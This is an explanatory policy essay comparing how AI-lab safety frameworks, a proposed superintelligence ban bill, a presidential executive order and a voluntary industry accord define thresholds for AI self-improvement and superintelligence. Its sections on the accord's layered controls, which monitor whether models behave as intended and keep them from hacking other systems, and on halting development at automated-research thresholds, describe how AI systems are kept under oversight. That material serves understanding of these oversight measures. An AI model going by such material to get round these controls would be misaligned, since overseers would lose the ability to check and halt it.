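OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when its models reach them. All three frameworks list the ability to speed up AI research as one of these capabilities.

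OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The company must then meet stricter security standards. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

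Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework recommends better protection against theft of the model's weights at both levels, with the strongest at the automation level. It also calls for a safety review before the company uses such a model internally on a large scale, which matters because a model can speed up research without going on sale.

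Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. So far, the threshold has led to an investigation by METR rather than a halt.

A company moving at double its old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires five times the pace of 2024. The measured speedup also depends on the baseline year. If a company's models were gaining 10 points a year on some index in 2020, 15 in 2024 and 30 now, its pace would have doubled since 2024 but tripled since 2020.

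Congress may make some of this compulsory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. The roundup describes this as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. If the bill's final wording is similar, its definition will be looser than Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy. A company might then have to report recursive self-improvement that it had not achieved by its own definition. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

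### Superintelligence in politics

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is based on performance and doesn't mention self-improvement.

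A ban on *developing* superintelligence has to apply before any superintelligence exists. If a developer trains a larger model and finds that it outperforms everyone at everything, the ban has already failed. Enforcing the ban therefore requires a second, lower threshold that inspectors can recognise in advance. The joint statement that Clark reproduces concerns one possible threshold, the automation of AI research.

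The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act bases its threshold on the amount of computation used in training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, along with plans for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The House version generally counts a system as advanced if training it took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, or deploying one they had not yet released, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This pause would apply to many models that nobody would call superintelligent.

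The permanent ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also AI whose actions could destroy or disempower humanity. The first part resembles the usual definitions of ASI, although "most fields" is a lower standard than "virtually all". The second part doesn't require breadth, so a narrow program that designed pathogens might meet it. The bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. A broad reading might include any model that is good at AI research.

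People who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, so researchers would want to know whether "human cognitive abilities" means those of the typical person or the best one. If it means the typical person's, prosecutors might argue that some current models already qualify.

Both bills are still in committee. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the ban at the top of their agenda, but President Trump could veto it.

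Trump's use of the word is much broader. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the text, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image. According to the order, today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the old term.

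For now, though, "SI" means whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to the clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter fits that definition, so the federal government now counts it as super intelligence. Read literally, the definition might exclude a system that chose its own objectives, even if it outperformed people at everything.

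The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. It doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can change the law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. No new definition appears to have been published by early December.

The word may still spread, because Trump announced in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process and might face a free-speech challenge. Under such a rule, a company that sold spam filters might have to describe them to investors as super intelligence, although most readers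 would take that to mean something very different.

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, its commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", whether or not those models are superintelligent. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

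1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.

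The first layer does not specify a capability level at which a company must stop. The accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single way of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company chooses its own examiner. The companies plan to agree on standards among themselves.

The accord is voluntary, but the companies have set deadlines for carrying it out. On 3 December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Arnold & Porter warns that a company that ignored its public promise might face claims of deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, of misleading investors.

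### Which thresholds can anyone measure?

| Document | Main criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economic value and breadth | OpenAI |
| Microsoft agreement, October 2025 to April 2026 | AGI, as defined in the contract | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Self-improvement | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Self-improvement | Google DeepMind |
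| Anthropic's AI R&D threshold | Self-improvement | Anthropic, with outside review by METR |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Level and breadth | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Computing power for the pause; level, breadth or danger for the ban | A new federal department |
| Executive Order 14434 | None of the four, since it covers all AI | Federal agencies |
| White House Accord | Work on frontier models | The companies and their auditors |

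Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run reaches 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector could check this from the number of chips and the time they ran. But computing power doesn't measure what a model can do. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about a ninth as many. The bill would therefore have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

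A threshold based on economic value can be measured in principle, once someone defines "most" work. A threshold based on level of capability is much harder to measure, because no existing test would show that a system outperforms every person at essentially everything. The Statement on Superintelligence uses this second kind of threshold, so it works better as a demand than as a legal standard.

Outsiders can only partly check whether a company has crossed a threshold for self-improvement. They can estimate how fast its models are improving, but to work out how much of the improvement is due to AI, they need internal data of the kind that Anthropic showed METR. The company therefore holds most of the evidence about whether it has crossed a threshold that would require it to take precautions.

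Measuring the pace of progress also takes time. At five times the old pace, a company would make more than a year's worth of progress in the 11 weeks that METR spent at Anthropic. OpenAI's test is slow too, because the fivefold pace has to last for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the test's condition for halting.

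A threshold based on ability, like Google DeepMind's automation level, could give an earlier warning. But someone would have to judge whether a model could replace any research team at Google before Google had replaced one. The company could have the model and a human team work separately on the same problem for a few months, then ask outside researchers to compare the results, though one team would be a small sample.
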